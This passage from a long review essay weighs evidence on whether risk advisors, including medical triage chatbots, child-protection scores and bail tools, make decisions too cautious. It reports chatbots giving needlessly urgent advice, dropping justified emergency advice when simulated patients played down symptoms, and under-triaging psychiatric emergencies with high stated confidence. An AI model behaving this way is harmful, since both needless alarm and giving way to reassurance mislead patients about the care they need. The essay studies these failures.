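The chatbot never sent a patient to an emergency department who could have stayed at home, and it mostly recommended a scheduled appointment. In all 33 emergencies that it got wrong, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

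Errors at the ends of a scale can go in only one direction, so the first row alone would make the chatbot look too cautious and the last row alone would make it look reckless. Advice cannot be too relaxed for a person who can stay at home, or too urgent for a person in an emergency. Even choosing among the four levels at random, with no lean toward caution or boldness, would give too much care to 75% of the first group and too little to 75% of the last.

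The chatbot's main failing in this test was poor discrimination, meaning that it did not reliably distinguish patients who needed more care from those who needed less. Its answers bunched in the middle, which Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest may be because extreme cases are rare in the data used to train such models. Making all of the advice a little less urgent would correct a chatbot that was overcautious with patients at every level. With this chatbot, it would fix many of the needless appointments but send every emergency patient to less urgent care. Moving every recommendation up one level would fix the 33 missed emergencies but make 287 correct answers too urgent.

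However, the evidence at both ends is thin. The emergency figure is based on only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, the chatbot recommended emergency care in all 128 responses.

In non-urgent cases, the chatbot recommended too much care far more often without test results (95.3% of cases) than with them (34.4%). For example, it always told a man with a sore throat to stay at home when a test for strep, a bacterial infection, had come back negative. Without the test, it usually told him to see a doctor within two days. The doctors who set the correct answers thought he could stay at home either way, but he had more reason to see a doctor if he didn't know whether he had strep, so some of this apparent overcaution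 may have been justified.

Other results suggest that the chatbot leans toward boldness. When the doctors accepted either a visit within 48 hours or immediate emergency care, the chatbot chose the 48-hour visit 72.7% of the time. In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, reassurance from friends or family also increased the share of changed recommendations, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of these changes stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

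### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said the service is built for longer conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than for one recommendation after one message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They could not use ChatGPT Health itself, so they gave one variant of each of the 60 descriptions to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied whether the case appeared in its original wording or in a patient's own style, and whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. In the four emergency descriptions, the models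 recommended less urgent care than the doctors had at these rates:

| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The format clearly matters, as OpenAI claimed, but the results looked worse when the models could answer more freely. Many of these answers were less dangerous than the score implies. The models typically told the patient to get care the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a home glucose test was high. The scale had only four levels, so this advice counted as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers judged both safe and appropriate.

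In an earlier experiment by the same group, which used a different description of asthma, the results looked better when chatbots could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of those attempts, but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a lettered option. Any single figure for how often chatbots miss emergencies therefore depends as much on the test as on the chatbot.

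Across all 60 descriptions, the free answers erred towards too much care in about 12% of judgments and too little in about 10%. That lean is much smaller than the ChatGPT Health figures suggest, though the two tests counted different cases.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test OpenAI's main claim, that follow-up questions improve the advice, because their experiment ended before the patient could reply. About 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient had not yet said or checked. They call a test with scripted replies the most important experiment missing from this research.

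Longer conversations can also make advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026), an October study of medical chatbots, used software to simulate patients. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but withdrew the advice to get urgent help when the patient played down the symptoms without giving new medical information. A version for Kenya at first kept the advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but kept it in all nine after the developers revised the system. A user who wants to hear that nothing is wrong may therefore be able to talk a chatbot out of justified caution.

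### Long lists of danger signs

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026) examined whether chatbots ask for more information when they need it. The researchers divided 500 cases into stages, so the first stage might mention only that a patient was dizzy and a later one might add other symptoms. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the correct response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did so without also settling on other advice, even though the researchers had told the models to be brief and safe.

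In May 2026, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5.5 with an example that comes close to what critics of risk advisors have in mind. They said they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The chatbot told them to sit down and eat something, then to call an ambulance if the dizziness was severe or came with any of a dozen other signs, such as chest pain or confusion. The questions that could have shown whether any of this was necessary came only at the end.

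The reply describes at length the dangers of staying at home but does not mention the downsides of an unnecessary trip to hospital. It is one-sided in the way the fifth premise predicts, except that it emphasises the harms of doing too little.

A long list of signs need not be excessive if each one calls for an ambulance, since people with none of them could safely ignore the list. But someone who is frightened or dizzy may not read it carefully, or may think a vague sign fits.

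Tests of other models show some lean towards too much care for minor complaints, but not a uniform one:

- *ChatGPT versions up to GPT-5.* *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* covers 22 versions and 45 cases. Nearly every version recognised both emergencies every time, but the best of them correctly recommended self-care in only 48% of the cases that called for it.
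- *Breathing problems.* *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too much care in 5.3% of responses and too little in 4.7%. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 7.3% and 13.3%, so it erred more often towards too little.
- *Urology.* Six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* generally recognised emergencies, but more often confused cases for home care with cases for a routine appointment.

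Users cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell good advice from bad. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026), the chatbots recommended too little care in 23 responses to psychiatric emergencies and expressed high confidence in all 23. They expressed high confidence in almost 96% of all rated responses.

### Whether people act on the advice

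Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other health professional. Their answers show that they wanted help with the decision, but not that the chatbot's advice changed it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having one of ten medical problems at home. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

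The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. They were also worse than the control group at identifying relevant conditions.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds or more of conversations, but users often omitted it from their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

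Choosing to stay at home means accepting a risk, so the trial also measured whether a chatbot changes people's willingness to take one. All four groups underestimated how urgent the problems were. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user would have picked a more urgent option than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers did not consider this difference statistically significant. If the difference was real, GPT-4o moved people closer to the right level of care, because they were otherwise not cautious enough.

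In Bean's study, the illnesses were imaginary and all three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully. Xi (2026), on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used a dedicated symptom-checking platform. The researchers examined both the care patients intended to seek and the care they sought, and found that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Such a platform may collect the details that Bean's participants left out.

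People may be easier to influence on moral questions, where they cannot check the answer. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which reported that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced users' judgments. If that is right, a chatbot that favours inaction could lead its users to favour it too. The influence may be weaker when people know the advice comes from a chatbot. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whether or not that belief was correct.

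## Field trials of risk scores in child protection and criminal courts

A field trial can test the argument's conclusion directly, whereas most of the evidence so far tests one premise at a time. Researchers give professionals a risk score in some real cases, withhold it in others, and compare the decisions and what happens to the people affected. In child protection and bail, caution usually means intervening. If risk scores make professionals too cautious, they should therefore lead to more investigations, removals and cash bail, and these extra interventions should do more harm than good.

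### Choosing which families to investigate

Workers at American child protection agencies often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a risk score for this decision in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomised households, so a family stayed in the same trial group if someone reported it again.

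The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The software relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use any information about the new allegation. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could consult the score if they wished. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

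Workers investigated about 30% of reports. The score did not noticeably change that rate, nor did it lead them to investigate high-scoring families more often, but it did change which families they chose. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Among children whom they did investigate, the agency found injuries in about 11% of the score group and 6% of the control group.

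Across the whole trial, children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 132 per 1,000 children, compared with 166). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit gave slightly stronger evidence (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, so this result could partly reflect a lucky choice. However, all six measures were lower in the score group, and other ways of combining them gave similar results.

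The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. Workers who had it wrote more often about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family, none of which the score described. Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. If so, the score did not make risk crowd out everything else, which is what the premise about salience would predict it to do.

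The trial also provides weak evidence that the score reduced needless investigation. When workers didn't have the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when they had it. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a clearer reduction. In a large county in the western United States, a technical fault meant that teams could see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the score's effect from about 130,000 records. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive kind of inquiry. They treated high-risk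 reports much as before. The effects were small and faded over time. The study was not randomised, and Vaithianathan leads the research programme that develops such scores, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### When workers disagree with a score

A score cannot make workers more cautious if they disregard it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams had access to a 20-point score, which they looked up after forming a view of the case.

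Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and found reasons to discount the others. They objected, for example, that the software gave too much weight to old problems or could not account for help a family was already receiving. They also made little use of mid-range scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." Overall, the scores and the decisions were not significantly related.

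Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, both times towards more intervention. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker no longer felt comfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. In a separate discussion, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". This is the kind of pressure described in the premise about blame.

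The researchers see the two changed decisions as a sign of risk aversion. They also cite a larger trial in the same county, in which workers with scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases but no fewer low-risk ones. Both findings are weak evidence of excessive caution. If changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would both favour intervention a quarter of the time. An accurate score should also lead workers to investigate some high-risk families they would otherwise have missed.

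The recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool. Workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant. Workers with more experience using the tool might rely on the scores more, although the effects in Haim and Vaithianathan's study weakened with time.

### More removals in Northampton County

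*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to what critics fear. The trial randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who decide which investigations need closer scrutiny received the risk score alongside the usual case records. When they had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

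The extra removals may have protected children, or they may have separated families who would have been safe together. Suppose that removal costs a child 1 unit of good if the home was safe and spares the child 3 units of harm if it was not. Leaving the child at home is then right as long as the risk of serious maltreatment is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The table shows two possible results of 100 extra removals:

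| Children who would have been maltreated at home | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 60 | +60 |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | −60 |

Maltreatment falls under both a good policy and an overcautious one, so a drop in later reports doesn't show which kind of policy is in place. The drop could also overstate how much children were protected. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a teacher or neighbour might have reported, and some of those reports would have been mistaken. However, the score also led to more services, which may have prevented harm without separating families.

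Reports are an unreliable measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% in the score group, while those from education professionals rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant. Hospital admissions for injuries fell more than police reports did.

The concentration of removals among the highest-risk children offers some reassurance but does not rule out excessive caution. Removal is a drastic step, and only 2% of the children in the Colorado trial were removed. Few low-risk children are near the threshold for removal, so even a general increase in caution would mostly affect the highest-risk children.

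Better outcome data could show whether the supervisors had become too cautious. Researchers would need to follow all the highest-risk children in both groups, including those who stayed at home, because the removed children alone have no fair comparison group. Deaths and injuries treated in hospital would measure the harm removal prevents. School results, mental health, later arrests and time spent away from home would capture some of the harm it causes. If the score group had fewer injuries and did about as well in other respects, the removals would look justified. If injuries were no rarer and the children did worse at school or in their mental health, the supervisors had probably become too cautious. Some of these effects would take years to appear.

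### Bail in Dane County

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool described at the beginning. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the last digit of each case number determined whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a score (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

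The software produced a recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it. This makes it possible to compare similar cases with and without the advice. The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report for the trial's interim data, which cover 1,891 cases:

| What the tool recommended | Judge demanded cash bail without seeing it | Judge demanded cash bail after seeing it |
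|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. The judge remained more lenient than the tool, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. When the judge saw the recommendation and rejected it, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision about 70% of the time.

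The final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern. Defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime got a signature bond in 45% of cases when the advice was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. Yet across all defendants, the rate of new crime was almost the same with the advice (28%) as without it (27%), and missed hearings and days in jail did not differ significantly.

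Randomisation also makes it possible to estimate whether needless cash bail became more common. In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 22.4% of all defendants in the group without advice received a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 21.3% in the group with advice. Two randomly formed groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond, so if 1.1 percentage points fewer of them received one, 1.1 points more must have faced cash bail. Total cash bail rose by only 0.4 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points.

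Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found, in the version of their study published in September 2025, that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often. A judge who always followed the advice would therefore have been more cautious and less accurate. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention.

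Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of any effect on crime or attendance. The scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If that estimate is right, much of the county's cash bail may have been excessive with or without the tool. When bail changes the behaviour of only 1 defendant in 20, it needlessly burdens the other 19, so it is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is at least 19 times as bad as each needless burden. A judge who could tell which defendants bail would influence could do better than this average.

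The trial took place in one county, and Grimon and Mills point out that the published evaluation by Imai and colleagues covers only one judge. Another judge might have deferred to the harsher recommendations more often.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Many courts adopt risk scores to imprison fewer people. In their brief for the American Constitution Society, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac describe the hope that scores will help courts reserve incarceration for the most dangerous offenders. Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, aiming to divert low-risk offenders from prison.

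Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Virginia had not randomised who received a score, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Dane County. In an earlier version, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

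The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other goals. This makes it hard to call their decisions too cautious, because a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may be overestimating the danger but may also believe that the crime deserves prison. The decision threshold used here accounts only for future harm, not for how much punishment someone deserves.

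Discretion can also let judges stay cautious about some people and not others. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which judges more often rejected recommendations of probation when the low-risk offender was Black. Black offenders received jail terms that were a month longer on average than those of similar offenders who were not Black. The software's advice was not the source of this extra harshness, because the judges were harsher than it recommended.

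In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the broader research on AI in judicial decisions and likewise concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### The laboratory prediction

In the loan half of Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw a score were more likely to refuse a loan at every level of perceived risk. None of the field studies found more intervention at every level of risk. The results from Dane County and Virginia look more like those from the bail half of the experiment, in which the score made decisions harsher for people who seemed dangerous and more lenient for the rest.

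However, refusals barely rose overall in the loan experiment either, because the score also made applicants seem safer. Rates of investigation or cash bail could likewise stay stable even if professionals gave risk more weight. The field studies cannot rule this out, because none of them measured professionals' beliefs about risk separately from their decisions. They are good evidence against a large general rise in intervention, but much weaker evidence about how scores affect the weight people give to risk.

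Expertise may be one reason why no general rise appeared. Green and Chen's participants had never done the job, whereas caseworkers and judges have their own information and settled ways of using it. In Colorado, workers combined the score with details of the allegation that the software lacked, and the Dane County judge was more accurate than the tool. But experience does not always lead people to override the right scores. The workers Eiermann and colleagues recorded often explained away a score without knowing how the software had produced it, and they might have dismissed an accurate warning just as readily.

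Limited capacity may matter more in child protection. If a team can investigate only 30 of 100 families and starts to count every risk double, the same 30 stay at the top of its list. Grimon and Mills suggest that legal, financial and time constraints may have kept the number of investigations steady. A loan officer in an online experiment and a doctor deciding whether to withhold a drug face no such limit. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because foster placements rose in Northampton County, and a judge can demand cash bail in one more case with little extra work.

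The design of the tools probably explains more. A drug alert appears only when there is a danger, but a team that sees a score of 2 out of 20 learns that a family is relatively safe. A low score can also make leniency easier to defend, as release recommendations may have done in Kentucky. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending cases, one of them involving an attack on his fiancée. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the assessment. The drop in cash bail for defendants whom the tool rated safe, and the drop in low-risk investigations in Haim and Vaithianathan's study, both fit this explanation. But low scores do not always reassure people, since lower-risk children in Northampton County were treated much as before.

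Finally, the studies may have missed some excessive caution. Like needless bail, a needless investigation leaves little trace in the records, and families may not know that software played a part. The AP could not identify any family that a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had recommended for mandatory investigation, because court records were sealed and families were not allowed to know their scores.

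This gap in the records matters little for the Colorado result, because the number of investigations did not rise, but a great deal in Northampton County, where the state took more children from their homes. The gap may also influence the professionals themselves. Child protection agencies have the same reason as judges to fear mistakes of leniency more than mistakes of caution, and Haim and Vaithianathan argue that agencies can therefore be expected to investigate too much. An agency that is already too cautious has less room to become more so, and it stands to gain more from a score that identifies the families it can safely leave alone.

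## How to test an advisor for excessive caution and which designs reduce it

Most of the field studies could show whether professionals intervened more often, but not whether each extra intervention was a mistake. A test for excessive caution therefore needs cases where the right choice is known.

### A test that could find the effect

Suppose researchers want to test a drug advisor on doctors. They collect descriptions of patients whose risk of harm is known from earlier records, and tell the doctors how each outcome will be scored. The risk is below the decision threshold in half of the cases, where prescribing is right, and above it in the other half. The researchers include both kinds because any warning would look good if every prescription were dangerous and bad if every one were safe.

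The researchers then randomly assign the doctors to three groups. The first group has no advisor. The second sees harms-only advice, such as a patient's estimated risk of bleeding from the drug. The third sees two-sided advice, which gives the same estimate and adds what is likely to happen without the drug. Comparing the first two groups shows how the warning changes doctors' decisions, and comparing the last two shows how much of that change comes from leaving out the likely outcome without the drug. Each doctor should stay in one group, because a doctor who has read a warning about one patient may remain wary with the next.

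A second group of doctors, divided among the same three conditions, only estimates the risk, as in Green and Chen's two-by-two design. The researchers should pay both groups for performance, which that experiment did not do, so that both have a similar reason to use the advice.

The doctors should also be able to order a test or ask a colleague, and the researchers should record how often they do. A form with only "prescribe" and "withhold" would not show when a warning leads doctors to refuse a drug for which they would otherwise have ordered a blood test first. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgement, and their accuracy fell by about 18 points.

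The test has to be large. Suppose doctors without an advisor prescribe for 80% of the patients who should have the drug, and the harms-only advisor lowers this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 decisions.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 4,200 decisions per group. The stopped trial of the warfarin alert analysed 342 orders in total, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

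Even 1,090 decisions per group are too few if each doctor makes several of them. Some doctors are bolder than others, so 20 decisions by one doctor provide less information than one decision by each of 20 doctors. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per doctor and *ρ* is the share of variation due to differences between doctors. With 20 decisions each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each group needs about 2,130 decisions from 107 doctors. With a *ρ* of 0.10, each group needs about 160 doctors. These figures count only decisions about patients who should have the drug, and each doctor must also judge patients who should not.

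### Telling a stricter threshold from better judgement

If doctors with the advisor prescribe less often to patients who should have the drug, they may have become too cautious, or they may have become much better at spotting dangerous cases while missing a few good prescriptions. To tell which, the researchers also need the results for patients who should not have the drug.

The table shows invented results for 100 patients with a 5% risk of harm and 100 with a 15% risk. As in earlier examples, the drug does either 1 unit of good or 9 units of harm, so the threshold is 10%. Prescribing gains 0.5 units on average for a low-risk patient and loses 0.5 for a high-risk one.

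| Advice | Low-risk patients treated | High-risk patients treated | Discrimination | Expected harms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 7.0 | 30 |
| Advisor A | 60 | 8 | 1.66 | 4.2 | 26 |
| Advisor B | 88 | 12 | 2.35 | 6.2 | 38 |
| Advisor C | 75 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.5 | 35 |

The discrimination score comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Researchers calculate it by converting each treatment rate to a position on a bell curve and taking the difference. A rate of 80% is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle and a rate of 20% is 0.84 below it, so the score is 1.68. If doctors simply become less willing to prescribe, both rates fall and the score stays about the same.

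With advisor A, the doctors prescribe less to everyone, tell patients apart no better than before, and do less good overall. With advisor B, they tell patients apart better and prescribe as often as they did without advice.

An advisor can make people too cautious and still be worth having. With Advisor C, treatment of low-risk patients falls from 80% to 75%, the same drop as in the sample-size example, yet patients are better off than with no advisor. If the doctors had combined the same discrimination with the right threshold, they would have produced about 38 units of good, about 3 more than they did with their extra caution.

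The separate risk estimates would help show whether advisor A led doctors to overestimate the danger or to give the same danger more weight.

### Measures that mislead

A hospital that counted only harms would choose advisor A because it has the fewest, even though A is the only one of the three that leaves patients worse off than no advisor. An advisor that made doctors too afraid to prescribe anything would score even better on that measure.

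Acceptance rates, the share of advice that users follow, don't show whether users accept the right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a model that separates how often people accept correct advice from how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a person is right in 70% of two-way choices and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI will correctly contradict the person 240 times and wrongly contradict them 140 times. Two users could each accept half of these 380 contradictions and get different results. A user who accepts 120 correct and 70 wrong ones ends up right in 750 cases, while a user who accepts 180 correct and 10 wrong ones ends up right in 870.

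*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to avoid this problem by checking whether people followed advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. These measures are an improvement, but they do not show excessive caution on their own, because following wrong advice to withhold a drug and following wrong advice to prescribe it both count as over-reliance. Researchers have to report the two errors separately.

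Override rates are just as hard to interpret. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Persuading doctors to override less often in settings like these could easily make care worse. A high override rate also doesn't rule out excessive caution, as the cephalosporin warnings showed.

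### Stating the cost of the cautious choice

Experiments have tested how two remedies affect caution: describing the downsides of the cautious choice and giving risks as numbers. Researchers have mostly measured compliance or accuracy, rather than caution, when testing tiered alerts, selective advice and asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice.

The closest tests of two-sided advice come from criminal sentencing, where the cautious choice is to detain someone for longer. In *Slippery scales*, Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2020) asked 234 Americans to sentence a fictional 17-year-old who had sold methamphetamine to up to six years in detention. Some participants read that each year of detention would probably prevent three violent crimes. Some read that each year would cost taxpayers $148,000, which could have paid for services known to reduce reoffending.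 Others read both statements or neither.

Participants who read about the cost gave an average of 1.96 years, nearly 29% less than the 2.75 years the others gave. The statement about prevented crimes had no detectable effect, with or without the cost beside it. Participants may have already believed that statement, because the researchers took its figure of three crimes from a pilot survey of people's beliefs. If so, warning people about a danger they already have in mind may add little caution, and mentioning the side they neglect may have a larger effect.

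The 301 participants in a second experiment received no facts about costs or benefits. Those who first listed three negative consequences of detaining the defendant gave sentences about 20% shorter than those who first listed three unrelated words. Listing positive consequences made no difference. This suggests that salience can reduce caution as well as increase it.

Professionals responded less. In *Nudges for Judges* (2022), Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues gave 87 Minnesota judges a robbery case and showed half of them a list of four harms of prison, including the burden on the defendant's family and a greater chance of later crime. The judges who saw the list gave an average sentence of 61.6 months, compared with 65.2 months for the others. This difference of about 6% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Sentencing guidelines recommended between 58 and 81 months,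 which may have limited the effect.

The downside of a cautious decision can also be something other than money or suffering, such as the use of limited prison space. In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, laypeople who had read a short message about prison capacity changed their recommendation from prison to probation for one defendant in four, mostly for less serious crimes.

None of these experiments used an AI advisor or had a correct prison sentence to compare answers against. They are good evidence that describing the other side makes people less cautious, but they cannot show that decisions improved. A two-sided drug alert could have a larger or smaller effect than a statement about prison costs, because the harms on both sides would fall on the same patient.

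### Numbers instead of words

European guidelines from 1998 define a "common" side effect as one affecting 1% to 10% of patients, and a "rare" one as affecting 0.01% to 0.1%. Readers take these words to mean much higher probabilities. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials of drug leaflets. People told that a side effect was "common" put its probability about 35 percentage points higher than people given a number. For "rare" side effects, the gap was about 10 points.

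*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a group of 120 patients taking statins who estimated a risk at 34.2% on average when it was described as "common" and 8.1% when it was given as the equivalent number. A patient with those estimates who would accept a risk of up to 10% would refuse the drug after reading the word but accept it after reading the number.

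The trials that Büchter and colleagues combined also measured willingness to take the drug. On a six-point scale, people who saw numbers scored higher, by 0.9 points for common side effects and 0.4 for rare ones. Even they tended to overestimate the risks, so the numbers probably brought them closer to the right level of caution without making them too incautious. But nearly all the participants were imagining the illness, and the researchers did not follow anyone up.

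A number can still mislead when it is given without the starting risk. In 1995, British doctors and the public heard that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. As Büchter and colleagues recount, many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra clot for every 7,000 women.

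Natural frequencies, such as "20 out of 100 patients", are a popular way to make risks clearer, but they can make decision makers more cautious. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) showed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of patients in psychiatric hospitals. Clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than when told that violence was 20% likely. The usual explanation is that a frequency makes readers picture 20 violent people. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested this idea in a survey of 226 clinical psychologists. Frequencies and vivid descriptions of violence both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

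Research on the public supports the same conclusion. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as 11 points higher when it was written as "x in 100" than as a percentage, and 30 points higher when it was written as "1 in x". However, some readers estimate risks more accurately from frequencies, and *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found no numerical format that reliably produced the lowest expectations of side effects. There is a strong case for replacing words with numbers, but only a weak one for choosing frequencies over percentages, at least to reduce caution.

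### Tiered alerts

A tiered system presents the most serious alerts differently from the rest, or hides the least serious ones. The best-known evidence is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared past alert records at two hospitals. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and if the most severe alerts blocked the order, the rate would be 100% whether or not doctors agreed with them.

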